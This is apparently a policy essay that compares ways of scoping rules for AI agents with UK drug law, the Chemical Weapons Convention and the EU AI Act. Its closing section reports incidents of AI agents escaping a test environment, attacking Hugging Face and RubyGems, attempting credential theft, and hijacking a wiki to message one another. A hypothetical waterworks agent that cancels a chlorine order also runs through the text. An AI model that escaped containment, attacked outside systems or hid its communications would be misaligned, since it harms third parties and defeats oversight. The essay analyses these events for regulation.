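New substances appeared quickly. The UK Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) reports that the EU's drugs agency learned of 48 new substances in 2011 and 101 in 2014, or about two a week. Worldwide, 155 countries and territories had reported 1,525 substances to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) by 6 August 2026 (UNODC, 2026). UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) counts 755 on the market in 2024, including 118 that nobody had identified before. Better laboratories and wider reporting probably explain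 some of the growth.

New drugs appear much faster than international bodies list them. In March 2026 the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs decided to place three new substances under international control (UNODC, 2026). Countries reported 110 substances for the first time in the 2025/6 reporting period. Most of these may never need a ban, since a new substance lasts less than two years on average in a national market. But a listing procedure that takes two years may therefore ban a drug after its sellers have moved on to another.

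Emergency procedures shorten the delay. The UK can ban a substance for 12 months while its scientific advisers assess the harm. But somebody has to notice the drug first, and the seller can start on another as soon as the ban is announced.

### Bans on whole families

A ban on a whole chemical family can cover variants made by slightly changing a molecule. The United States placed the family of substances related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid, under temporary control in February 2018 and made the control permanent in July 2025 through the HALT Fentanyl Act (Congressional Research Service, *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*, 2025). China banned the family in May 2019. Under such a ban, a seller who wants a legal substitute has to find a different family with the same effect, which should be harder than altering one molecule.

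A ban on the fentanyl family does not cover nitazenes, which are opioids with a different structure. Nitazenes have since spread widely. Protodesnitazene, which countries first reported in 2025/6, had reached nine countries on five continents by August 2026. After China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025, laboratories detected more orphines, which belong to another family.

The most common orphine, cychlorphine, is more potent than fentanyl. By May 2026 UNODC had records of it in 182 drug seizures and 78 fatal overdoses, most of which also involved other drugs. Standard test strips probably won't detect it. A replacement can therefore be more dangerous than the drug it replaces, partly because both the law and the detection tools are out of date.

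This looks like Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy, applied to families of drugs instead of single molecules, and UNODC describes the appearance of cychlorphine as consistent with "adaptive substitution". But cychlorphine had been spreading since 2024, so China's ban in July 2025 can't have started the spread. Heroin also became scarcer after Afghanistan banned drug production in 2022, and Dawan Africa's *UNODC warns global drug trade is rapidly evolving* reports that traffickers are turning to fentanyls, nitazenes and orphines as alternatives to heroin. That shortage would have created demand for synthetic opioids with or without family bans, but it doesn't explain why traffickers prefer one synthetic family to another. The bans may well have influenced that choice, though nobody has measured by how much.

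Family bans can also cover too much. When the UK banned a "third generation" of synthetic cannabinoids in December 2016, it had to leave out several compounds with legitimate medical uses. For orphines, the UK's advisers now recommend both a family definition and a list of individual substances.

### Drugs that are "substantially similar"

The United States tried a more general approach in 1986 with the Analogue Act. The US Supreme Court's *McFadden v. United States* (2015) describes the Act as covering substances "substantially similar" to those on the federal schedules. Prosecutors can treat an unlisted drug as a listed one if it resembles a listed drug in both structure and effect and the seller intends people to consume it.

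Such a test covers a new drug from the day it goes on sale, but nobody can look up whether a particular drug is covered. Chemists can disagree about whether two structures are substantially similar, and a jury may not settle the question until long after the sale.

Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", a street name for a group of synthetic stimulants, and a jury convicted him under the Analogue Act. He argued that "substantially similar" was too vague and that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew about the similarity. An appeals court rejected the vagueness argument. The Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and held unanimously that prosecutors must prove either that the seller knew the substance was illegal under the drug laws or that he knew the specific features that make it an analogue (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS clarifies the knowledge requirement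 applicable to prosecutions*, 2015). A seller who knows the substance is illegal is guilty even if he can't name it, and so is one who knows exactly what the drug is and what it does but has never heard of the Act.

JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) noted that the decision could make it harder to convict people who sell modified drugs. That is a reasonable consequence when an honest seller could misread the definition. Requiring proof of knowledge would be awkward for AI agents, as would Buell's search for bad faith, because there may be no one who knew what the agent would do.

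### The UK's ban by effect

The UK went further with the Psychoactive Substances Act, which took effect on 26 May 2016. It covers every non-exempt substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it", without reference to a list of banned drugs. A substance has a psychoactive effect if it affects the person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Making, supplying or importing such a substance for people to consume can lead to seven years in prison. Possessing it for personal use is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody.

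The definition depends on a substance's effect and applies regardless of its potential to do harm, as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Have legislative changes curbed use of ‘legal highs’?* notes. On its own it would have banned coffee, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines, along with activities such as health care and research. It also exempts drugs that the 1971 Act already controls.

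The Act lists what is allowed instead of what is banned, much as Yudkowsky recommended for AI systems, so a new drug that nobody has thought of is illegal to sell by default. This approach could ban legitimate products by mistake, but when the Home Office reviewed the Act in 2018, it knew of no exempted trade or activity that had suffered, and the government had not needed to amend the exemptions.

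Before the Act took effect, there was a dispute over whether it should cover poppers, which are alkyl nitrites that people inhale for a brief rush and that many gay men use. In January 2016 the House of Commons rejected an amendment that would have exempted them. In March the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises the government, concluded that poppers were already outside the definition because they don't act directly on the central nervous system. The government accepted this. Everybody agreed on what poppers do to people who inhale them, but they disagreed about whether an indirect effect on the brain counted, which the text of the Act didn't specify.

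Several defendants who sold nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, claimed that their canisters were exempt as medicinal products because the gas is also an anaesthetic. The Court of Appeal held that this depends on the individual product, and that canisters are not medicine if they were not made for medical use and are supplied purely for recreation. In another case, the court found that the gas is psychoactive within the meaning of the Act. The general definition survived these challenges, but sellers now argued about the list of exceptions instead of the list of banned drugs. In November 2023 the UK also banned nitrous oxide by name, as a Class C drug.

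### What changed after the ban

The Act aimed to end open sales, reduce use, reduce harm, and end the "cat and mouse" game in which new drugs replaced banned ones. The Home Office concluded in 2018 that the Act had largely achieved all of these aims except the last.

Open sales almost disappeared. Police forces reported that 31 "head shops", which sell drug paraphernalia, had closed and that 332 retailers no longer sold the drugs. The National Crime Agency had identified 104 British websites that sold them. When the ban began, 68 of these closed or stopped selling the drugs, 17 said they had moved elsewhere in the EU, and 19 stayed active. By August 2017, only three of those 19 remained. Street dealers took over much of the trade, especially in synthetic cannabinoids.

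| Measure | Year before the Act | Year after | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in England and Wales who used the drugs in the past year | 244,000 | 143,000 | Household surveys miss prisoners and homeless people |
| Users who last got them from a shop | 25% | 13% | The later question also covered nitrous oxide |
| Substances new to the UK in government drug tests | 8 | 8 | Small numbers, and the samples came from different places each year |
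| Different new psychoactive substances in samples sent to a Welsh testing service | 128 | 73 | The UK moved many synthetic cannabinoids to the 1971 Act during the year |
| Deaths involving them, England and Wales | 42 | 30 | Too few to establish a trend |
| Deaths involving them, Scotland | 125 | 304 | Mostly etizolam, and most also involved other drugs |

The third row is the most direct evidence on bypass. New psychoactive drugs kept appearing even though each was illegal as soon as somebody invented it, which should have removed any legal advantage in inventing one. The Home Office suggested that chemists may still be trying to avoid other countries' laws, or that customers like novelty.

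Its remaining explanation was that the 1971 Act has heavier penalties. In England and Wales in 2017, the average prison sentence for supplying a substance under the new Act was 8 months. The averages for producing or supplying drugs under the 1971 Act ranged from 15 months for Class C to 45 months for Class A. A dealer who replaced a Class A drug with an unlisted one could therefore expect a much shorter sentence. A general ban removes the reason to look for unlisted drugs only if its penalties are close to those for listed ones.

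The general definition also required more evidence. Before a prosecution, a laboratory had to match the drug to a reference sample, and experts had to show that it was psychoactive. In Scotland, where the law requires corroboration, suitable evidence was not ready until May 2017, and no one was prosecuted in the Act's first year. England and Wales had 215 prosecutions under the Act in 2017, compared with about 42,000 under the 1971 Act, which also punishes possession.

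The two laws sometimes interfered with each other. In December 2016 the Advisory Council recommended a temporary ban on etizolam, a sedative, because of its harms. The minister refused. Possessing a drug under a temporary order is not an offence, even in prison, and the order exempts the drug from the 2016 Act, which makes possession in prison an offence. A temporary ban would therefore have weakened control of etizolam in prisons, where the government was most worried about drug use. The UK put etizolam on the permanent list six months later.

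### How much of this did the Act cause?

The ban applied to the whole UK at once, so there was no comparable region without it. Before the Act took effect, police and local officials in Scotland had almost eliminated shop sales, and shops in Northern Ireland had stopped selling the drugs. Calls to the poisons service about them were also falling by then.

The Home Office still had a fairly good argument that the Act reduced use. Among people who also took other illegal drugs, the share who had used a new psychoactive substance fell from 7.7 to 4.2 percent in a year. Among everyone else it stayed at 0.1 percent, which makes it unlikely that people had just become less willing to admit to something that was now illegal. Overall use of other drugs hardly changed, so the fall wasn't part of a general decline. Users and drug workers also said the new substances had become more expensive and harder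 to find.

The argument doesn't apply to nitrous oxide, which 2.3 percent of adults had used in 2013/14 and 2.4 percent in 2016/17, or to prisons, where use of synthetic cannabinoids continued or grew. The Home Office couldn't tell how many people had switched to other drugs, so it couldn't say whether total drug use or total harm had fallen. The rise in Scottish deaths doesn't prove that the Act did damage, because nobody knows how many people would have died without it.

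Transform, which campaigns for the legal regulation of drugs, read the same findings as an admission of "extensive failure". Its *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) emphasises that sales moved to street dealers and new drugs kept appearing. Both readings are partly right. The Act did well against shopkeepers, whose business depended on their products being legal, and poorly against dealers who were already breaking the law. A better scope definition can stop people from using a legal gap, but it has little effect on those willing to break the law.

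### From drugs to actions

Each kind of drug law has a counterpart for the waterworks agent that cancelled the chlorine order.

| Drug law | Counterpart: the agent needs approval before it … | Does it cover the cancelled order? |
|---|---|---|
| Named substance | cuts the chlorine dose | No |
| Chemical family | changes the dosing, storage or purchase of chlorine | Yes |
| Substantial similarity | cuts the chlorine dose, or does anything substantially similar in method and result | Arguable |
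| Effect, with exemptions | does anything capable of making the water unsafe, except for listed routine tasks | Yes |

The family clause covers the order but not an action that lets sewage into the mains, just as a fentanyl ban doesn't cover nitazenes. The similarity clause has a problem that drug law mostly avoids. Chemists can compare two structures, but there is no agreed way to compare turning down a dial with emailing a supplier. The two actions have the same result but their methods have nothing in common, so if the clause required similarity in both, as the Analogue Act does, a court might well decide that it didn't apply.

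The effect clause works best in theory, but the UK could enforce its Act because a drug has the same properties in every laboratory, so a chemist can test it before anyone takes it. The effects of an action depend on the circumstances. For example, cancelling the chlorine order is harmless if another supplier's delivery has already arrived, but dangerous if the tank is nearly empty. Tests of an AI model's capabilities are the closest equivalent to a laboratory test, but their results are much less conclusive.

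The exemptions would also be harder to write. People have used alcohol, caffeine and nicotine for centuries, so Parliament knew which psychoactive products it wanted to exempt. A general-purpose AI agent may do thousands of different harmless things in a week, many of them for the first time.

AI regulators may have an easier task in one respect, because only a few well-known companies develop the most capable models, while thousands of anonymous dealers sell drugs. These companies are more like the shopkeepers who stopped selling legal highs than the dealers who replaced them. This advantage is smaller for models that anybody can download and modify.

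### The general-purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended use. Article II, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) publishes, begins by defining a toxic chemical very broadly, as any chemical that can kill, temporarily disable or permanently injure people or animals by interfering with their life processes. The definition applies regardless of the chemical's origin or method of production.

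Such a chemical, or an ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the Convention allows and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion. The allowed purposes are peaceful ones (such as industry, farming, research and medicine), protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

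Chlorine, for example, is not a chemical weapon when a waterworks keeps enough of it to disinfect a town's water, but it becomes one when an army fills shells with it, even if the army never fires them. The condition on type and quantity lets inspectors check a claim about intentions against the chemicals actually held. A thousand-year supply of chlorine in a small town would be hard to justify as water treatment.

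The three schedules in the Chemical Weapons Convention's Annex on Chemicals serve a different purpose, which is to determine routine declarations and inspections. Schedule 1 has the strictest controls and contains the most toxic known warfare agents and their key ingredients. A state may keep small amounts for permitted purposes such as research, but inspectors track these amounts to the milligram, according to Chemistry World. Chlorine isn't on any schedule, yet its use as a weapon in Syria violated the Convention.

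The criterion's weak point is its exceptions. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs, and more than 100 hostages died. The dispute was over whether the exception for "law enforcement" covered that kind of use, not whether the drugs were on a schedule. It lasted until 2021, when the Convention's members voted that the exception does not cover it.

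### Novichok

Novichoks are nerve agents that, by most accounts, the Soviet Union developed in secret. Rumours about them circulated for years. Kelle (2022) recounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the OPCW's scientific advisers looked into the matter in 2011 but found no data that could confirm which chemicals these were or what they did. The Convention's schedules had not changed since it took effect in 1997.

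On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter were poisoned with a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury, but both survived. That June, the same chemical poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury and killed one of them, Dawn Sturgess. The agent was not on any schedule, but the general ban still covered it. Nine days after the Salisbury attack, the UK told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was probably responsible, which Russia called unfounded. They disputed who had carried out the attack, and Russia had no defence in the fact that the agent was unlisted.

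Changing the schedules took more than two years. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an amendment in October 2018, and Russia proposed its own in November. The joint proposal, like some drug laws, covered whole chemical families. Its two families had at least 300 billion possible members, while Russia's proposal covered only seven of those chemicals, plus three other groups. Critics of the joint proposal said that its families might include low-toxicity substances and still leave out other Novichoks. In November 2019 the members adopted the joint proposal and most of the Russian one. The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW guidance (2020).

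About ten weeks later, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW (2020) found that the nerve agent in his samples resembled chemicals in two of the new entries but was not listed. So even a definition of a family of billions of chemicals did not cover a closely similar one. Kelle concludes that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete".

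The agent may have existed long before the amendment, so this was not necessarily a deliberate bypass. Using an unlisted agent did not make the attack legal, but it may have made the agent easier to keep out of declarations and harder for laboratories to identify.

Navalny survived, but he died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, the UK, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American dart frogs (WYSU, 2026). According to their joint statement, they told the OPCW that Russia had breached the Convention (German Federal Foreign Office, 2026). The Convention's definition of a toxic chemical includes natural poisons, so the five governments could make the accusation without waiting for epibatidine to be listed. Russia maintains that he died of natural causes (Kyiv Post, *‘Absurd Insinuations’*).

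### What the missing listing cost

Until June 2020, the special duties for Schedule 1 chemicals did not apply to the Novichoks. As Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) explains, the general criterion forbids using any toxic agent as a weapon, while a Schedule 1 listing adds duties to declare and destroy the listed agent. An inspector who finds an undeclared stock of a listed agent can also start from the missing declaration, but if the agent is unlisted, the inspector must first ask what the stock is for.

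The lack of knowledge about Novichoks may have mattered more. In 2018 the OPCW's advisers found no reliable public data on how toxic the agents were, how to treat victims or how to detect them. Since the amendment, the OPCW has added several Novichoks to the database its laboratories use to identify chemicals. Scientists could have done some of this work without a listing, but a listing gives an organisation a reason and a mandate to do it.

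It is easy to exaggerate the harm of leaving a chemical off the strictest schedule. Schedule 2, which has milder controls, already covered some related chemicals. The Convention also requires states to declare all their chemical weapons, listed or not, and the UK accused Russia of failing for years to do so. A government that hides a weapons programme despite that general duty would probably also hide it from an inspector with a longer list, so listing has the most effect on laboratories that obey the rules.

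The general ban's complete definition of what is forbidden settled the legal question quickly after the 2020 poisoning, but it could not make a powerful state like Russia cooperate. The OPCW had a team ready to go to Russia, but the visit never took place. In October 2021, 45 states formally put questions to Russia, which sent back documents that did not answer them. The members could have demanded a challenge inspection, the Convention's strongest tool for checking compliance, but had not yet done so.

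### From chemicals to AI agents

General-purpose AI models are more like chlorine than Novichok. They have many ordinary uses and a few terrible ones, so a rule based on purpose looks attractive. Such a rule would cover a person who directs an AI agent to poison a town's water, whatever method the agent uses.

The general-purpose criterion would not cover the cancelled chlorine order, because the town, the developer and the AI agent were all trying to save money, which is a permitted purpose. The Convention can rely on intention because people rarely put a nerve agent in a bomb by accident, but an AI agent can cause a disaster even when everyone involved means well. A safety standard that copied the criterion would therefore cover misuse but not accidents or agents that pursue goals nobody gave them.

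The condition on type and quantity carries over better to AI agents, because a regulator can check whether an agent's permissions and resources fit its job without knowing what anyone intends. An agent that orders chlorine for one town needs a purchasing account with a modest limit. If it can also shut down pumps in the next county or rent thousands of computers, its operator should have to explain why.

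The schedules are harder to imitate for AI. Inspectors can weigh a stock of chemicals and check it against a declaration, but they can't weigh a copied model, which can be on another continent within hours. Classification can be difficult even for chemicals. Kelle points out that a chemist can compare a molecule with a family description, but the officials who oversee compliance often can't and would need software to do it. An official who had to decide whether an agent's latest plan belonged to a listed family of dangerous actions couldn't make such a comparison, because a plan has no molecular structure.

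## The EU AI Act's lists of uses, harms and systemic risks

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, defines the scope of its duties in three ways. The duties for high-risk systems apply to an exhaustive list of uses, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to a list of harms. The duty to assess systemic risks is based on an open description of harm, and a voluntary code adds four risks that its signatories must always assess.

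### High-risk uses

Annex III of the Act names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each area contains specific uses, 25 entries in all, and only systems for those uses count as high-risk under the annex. In education, for example, the list includes software that marks exams but not software that draws up the school timetable.

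A high-risk system is still legal. Its provider, usually the company that develops it, has to manage its risks, document it and make human oversight possible. AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, can be classed as high-risk under a separate rule.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) gives the most detailed reading of Annex III. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission appears not to have published one by early December.

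Whether the high-risk rules apply depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Providers can apply this test before the product goes on sale, but it also gives them some control over whether the rules apply. To limit this control, the European Commission will treat high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Ruling out hiring in the terms of service won't help if the advertisements show the system ranking job applicants. If the exclusion is genuine and an employer ranks applicants with the system anyway, the employer can take on the provider's duties.

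The list includes water supply, but only for AI that works as a "safety component". Suppose the town bought its waterworks agent in two parts, one that sets the chlorine dose and one that buys supplies. The dosing agent qualifies because its purpose is to keep the water safe. The purchasing agent is meant to save money, and under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a system used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency is not a safety component. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is one, even if its provider calls it an efficiency tool. If a purchasing error could leave the town without chlorine, the purchasing agent probably qualifies too.

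Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives a similar product example from the draft. Software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component, because its failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning or an explosion. Applying this entry in the list of uses therefore requires assessing consequences.

Annex III also differs from Clause A in that it lists uses of a system rather than actions. The agent could bypass Clause A by taking an action that isn't listed, but once a system qualifies under Annex III, the duties cover everything it does, including cancelling the chlorine order. A bypass of Annex III has to come earlier, when the provider decides what the system is for.

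### The filter

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system for a listed use if it meets any one of four conditions, on the reasoning that such a system doesn't materially influence a decision. The examples below are from the European Commission's draft.

| Condition | Meets it | Doesn't meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" |
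| Improves finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed decision | Proposes a substantially different decision |
| Detects patterns in past decisions | Looks for inconsistencies in completed eligibility checks | Proposes outcomes for live cases |
| Preparatory task | Shows a benefits officer the relevant law | Recommends what to decide in a particular case |

A system that meets one of the conditions is exempt even if some risk remains, and one that meets none stays classified as high-risk even if it is harmless. Nobody separately checks whether the system is dangerous. Legislators justified the filter by consequences but wrote it as another closed list. The Commission softens this a little by reading the conditions narrowly and in light of their purpose.

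The filter never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's work, health or reliability. A tool that looks for inconsistencies in a firm's hiring decisions might meet the third condition, but it stays high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Customs software that assesses shipments by container number and route doesn't profile people, because it evaluates goods.

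Providers decide for themselves whether the filter applies, but they have to document their reasoning and register the system in a public EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

In the Commission's view, human involvement never changes whether a use is on the list, even if a person approves every output. It matters for the filter only as evidence that the system's task is minor.

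### Split systems and linked agents

A provider might also try to split a system into parts that look harmless. Suppose a company sells a hiring tool as three agents. The first turns CVs into tables, the second marks gaps in employment, and the third moves the applicants with the fewest gaps to the top. The company could argue that the first agent performs a narrow procedural task and the second a preparatory one.

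The European Commission would assess all three as one system because together they influence who gets an interview, so none of them could use the filter. The same applies to AI agents that work through linked actions. A component stays outside the system only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't materially influence the decision. Clause B has no such rule, so the waterworks agent could split one shutdown into several small ones.

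The rule still depends on intention, since linked agents count as one system only if they jointly serve an intended high-risk purpose. If a manager asks a general office assistant to "deal with the applications", and the assistant calls on two other companies' agents to produce a shortlist, perhaps no provider intended that combination. The employer might become the provider by changing the system's purpose, but that is harder to argue if the manager never knew how the assistant produced the shortlist.

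If a provider misuses the filter, national market surveillance authorities can re-examine the system under Article 80 and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. If they find that the provider misclassified the system to circumvent those rules, they can also impose a penalty under Article 99. The penalty depends on the provider's motive, much as Buell recommends for evasion in general. Neither power covers a harmful system that isn't on the list.

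### Two bakers and a loan

One entry in Annex III covers AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning human beings, not companies. Suppose two bakers each ask a bank for €50,000 to replace an oven. Maria borrows in her own name, and the bank uses AI to examine her personal finances. Jonas borrows through his company and personally guarantees the loan, so the bank uses another AI to examine the company's accounts and his ability to pay.

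The system that scores Maria is high-risk. According to the European Commission's draft, the one that scores Jonas isn't, even though it evaluates him as a person, because the loan mainly benefits his company. With either system, a baker may lose a business if it wrongly recommends a refusal, or a home if it recommends a loan the baker can't repay.

A sole trader is harder to classify. Under the draft, sole traders count as natural persons in their commercial activity. But in the example just below, a system scoring the owner of an unincorporated business doesn't evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. Many sole traders keep their business and private money in one account, so a bank would struggle to tell which statement applies.

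There is a case for excluding companies. Annex III is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and most company lending has little to do with them. A bank can also tell immediately whether a borrower is a company. Schuett rated definitions based on applications as precise and practicable but under-inclusive, and this entry fits that rating, except for sole traders.

The draft draws similar distinctions in biometrics. A camera system that follows a suspect by matching the person's walk against a database performs biometric identification, but one that follows a person by a red scarf doesn't, even though the person may be watched just as closely. Software that infers emotions from typing rhythm uses biometric data, but software that infers them from the words doesn't. Because language models are good at inferring emotions from text, using the words may become the more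 common method, and this entry would then not cover much of the practice it was written for.

### Changing the lists

The Commission can add a use to Annex III without new legislation. Under Article 7, the use must fall in one of Annex III's eight areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Article's eleven criteria for judging this risk include how autonomously the system acts, what harm it has already caused, how many people it could affect, whether those people can opt out, and how easily somebody can correct the result. To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it won't lower the overall level of protection.

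Under Article 7, the Commission therefore uses consequences to decide what goes on the list, which then determines who has duties. The Commission does the difficult work of estimating risk once, and thousands of providers only have to read the result. In Kaplow's terms, this keeps the cost of applying the law low, provided that the Commission, which must review the list every year, keeps it up to date.

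But the Commission can't add a ninth area, however dangerous a new use might be. Adding one requires an amendment to the Act, as did a recent addition to Article 5, which lists prohibited practices. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025 and included social scoring and emotion recognition at work. None specifically covered apps that turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude.

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists systems that generate such images without consent, or child sexual abuse material, as a ninth prohibited practice. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, 22 months after the others. The amending regulation refers to technological and social developments since 2024. Improved image generators surely made the problem worse, but an app called DeepNude was already notorious in 2019, so leaving this practice off the original list was at least partly an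 oversight.

The new ban has a wider trigger than Annex III. It names a specific outcome without limiting how a system reaches it. It covers providers whose systems are intended to produce the material, and also providers whose systems foreseeably and reproducibly do so and lack reasonable safeguards. A company that sells a general image generator therefore can't avoid the ban by saying that the product isn't meant for making nudes. The ban applies to people who use the system only if they set out to make such material.

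### Is the list too narrow or too wide?

People who find Annex III too narrow can cite the legislators' explanation of the 2026 amendments. The amendments extend permission to process sensitive personal data to providers of AI systems that are not high-risk, so that they can find and correct bias. In explaining why, the European Union mentions tools that score applications for public permits and licences, and says that bias in them can effectively prevent certain groups from accessing public services. Annex III is meant to prevent this kind of harm, but the amendment allows these providers to look for bias without requiring them to do so.

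Another gap depends on who uses the system. According to the draft guidelines, an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is acting on its own behalf. The law enforcement entries therefore do not cover its system, although a mistaken alert could put an innocent customer under suspicion.

Other laws cover some of these gaps. A use missing from Annex III is free of the Act's high-risk duties, but data protection and consumer law apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 7 also requires the Commission to consider what protection existing law provides.

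Critics who say the category is too wide have had more success. Legislators concluded that the original definition of a safety component was unclear and could classify systems as high-risk when their dangers did not justify it. The new definition excludes software that only improves convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger people. Legislators also moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime, and the EU's machinery regulation will contain the corresponding AI requirements. The Commission's draft had already taken a moderate view. Mondaq notes that under the draft, most smart-home appliances would be outside the category if their failure led only to discomfort or higher bills.

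The profiling rule probably covers some systems that pose little danger, because a provider can't use the filter even if the profiling hardly affects anyone. But a rule that depended on how much each profile mattered would bring back the case-by-case judgement that the list was meant to avoid.

Both complaints can be right, since a list can miss harmful lending software and still cover harmless hiring software. We can only predict how serious either error will be, because the high-risk duties have not begun.

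| Rules | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

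The delay happened mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026 and covers only quality management.

The dates also create a way around the list. The high-risk rules don't cover a system that is on the market before they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. Later units of the same model are also exempt. A provider could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027, leave its design alone and stay outside the rules indefinitely. If the tool is intended for public authorities, however, it must comply by August 2030. AI products change often, so most providers would probably lose the exemption before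 long.

### Serious incidents

The Act's reporting duties depend on a closed list of four harms, which concern people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, and property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers high-risk systems, lists early warning as the first aim of reporting. A definition that requires harm to have already occurred suits this aim poorly, though people in one town can still learn of a danger from a report of an accident in another.

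The same definition applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which it fits even less well. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* traces the problem to the Act's drafting. Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and didn't adapt it when they added rules for models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

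In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part in the attack. LawAI finds that, of the four harms, only harm to property could plausibly apply. But "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the attack didn't damage any. Based on the wording alone, OpenAI may have had no duty to report the incident, but it reported it anyway.

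It didn't report an earlier incident at RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. On 11 May 2026, OpenAI's agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages there. The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* reports that three AI researchers found the agents had tried to steal users' credentials through a previously unknown flaw and had run their own code on the servers of a related documentation site. RubyGems had to stop new registrations temporarily but found no evidence that the attempts succeeded. OpenAI confirmed the incident and said its agents had used the platform to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

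A company lawyer could conclude that this incident matches none of the four harms on the list. Nobody was hurt, and no physical property was damaged. A package registry is probably not critical infrastructure, and in any case only irreversible disruption counts. Stolen credentials might have meant a breach of data protection duties, but the agents apparently got none. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI didn't report the incident, although only OpenAI knows its reasons.

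OpenAI did report another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission confirmed receiving the report but wouldn't say when. The wiki incident doesn't obviously fit the four harms any better than the RubyGems incident does, so the definition's wording probably didn't determine which of the two OpenAI reported.

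The Commission has tried to interpret the definition more broadly. Its guidelines on general-purpose models count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, including cases of "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model's parameters leave a secure environment. LawAI argues from the word "self" that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, also requires companies to report serious breaches that their models directly or indirectly lead to. Neither text binds a court. Running code on somebody else's servers may well be a breach, but neither text defines when a breach is "serious".

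A better list of harms would not settle whether the Act applies to models not yet on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) describes a debate among lawmakers and lawyers over how this applies when a model escapes from a contained test and attacks real systems. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption probably puts the Hugging Face attack outside the reporting duty.

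LawAI argues that the definition can still cover the incident. The main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. Because the definition covers incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly", Sol's involvement could bring in the whole incident, including what the internal model did. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on a public model having been involved, so it may not cover the RubyGems incident, where OpenAI's agents appear to have been in a training run two months earlier.

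LawAI wants the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, to confirm that attacks by models count as reportable incidents. It would also include near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk, and incidents caused by purely internal models if the incidents have a substantial impact in the EU. To encourage companies to report doubtful cases, it suggests protecting those that do from sanctions, as aviation regulators do. That protection would make over-reporting less risky, whereas a clearer definition would mainly help companies that already want to comply.

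### Systemic risks and the Code of Practice

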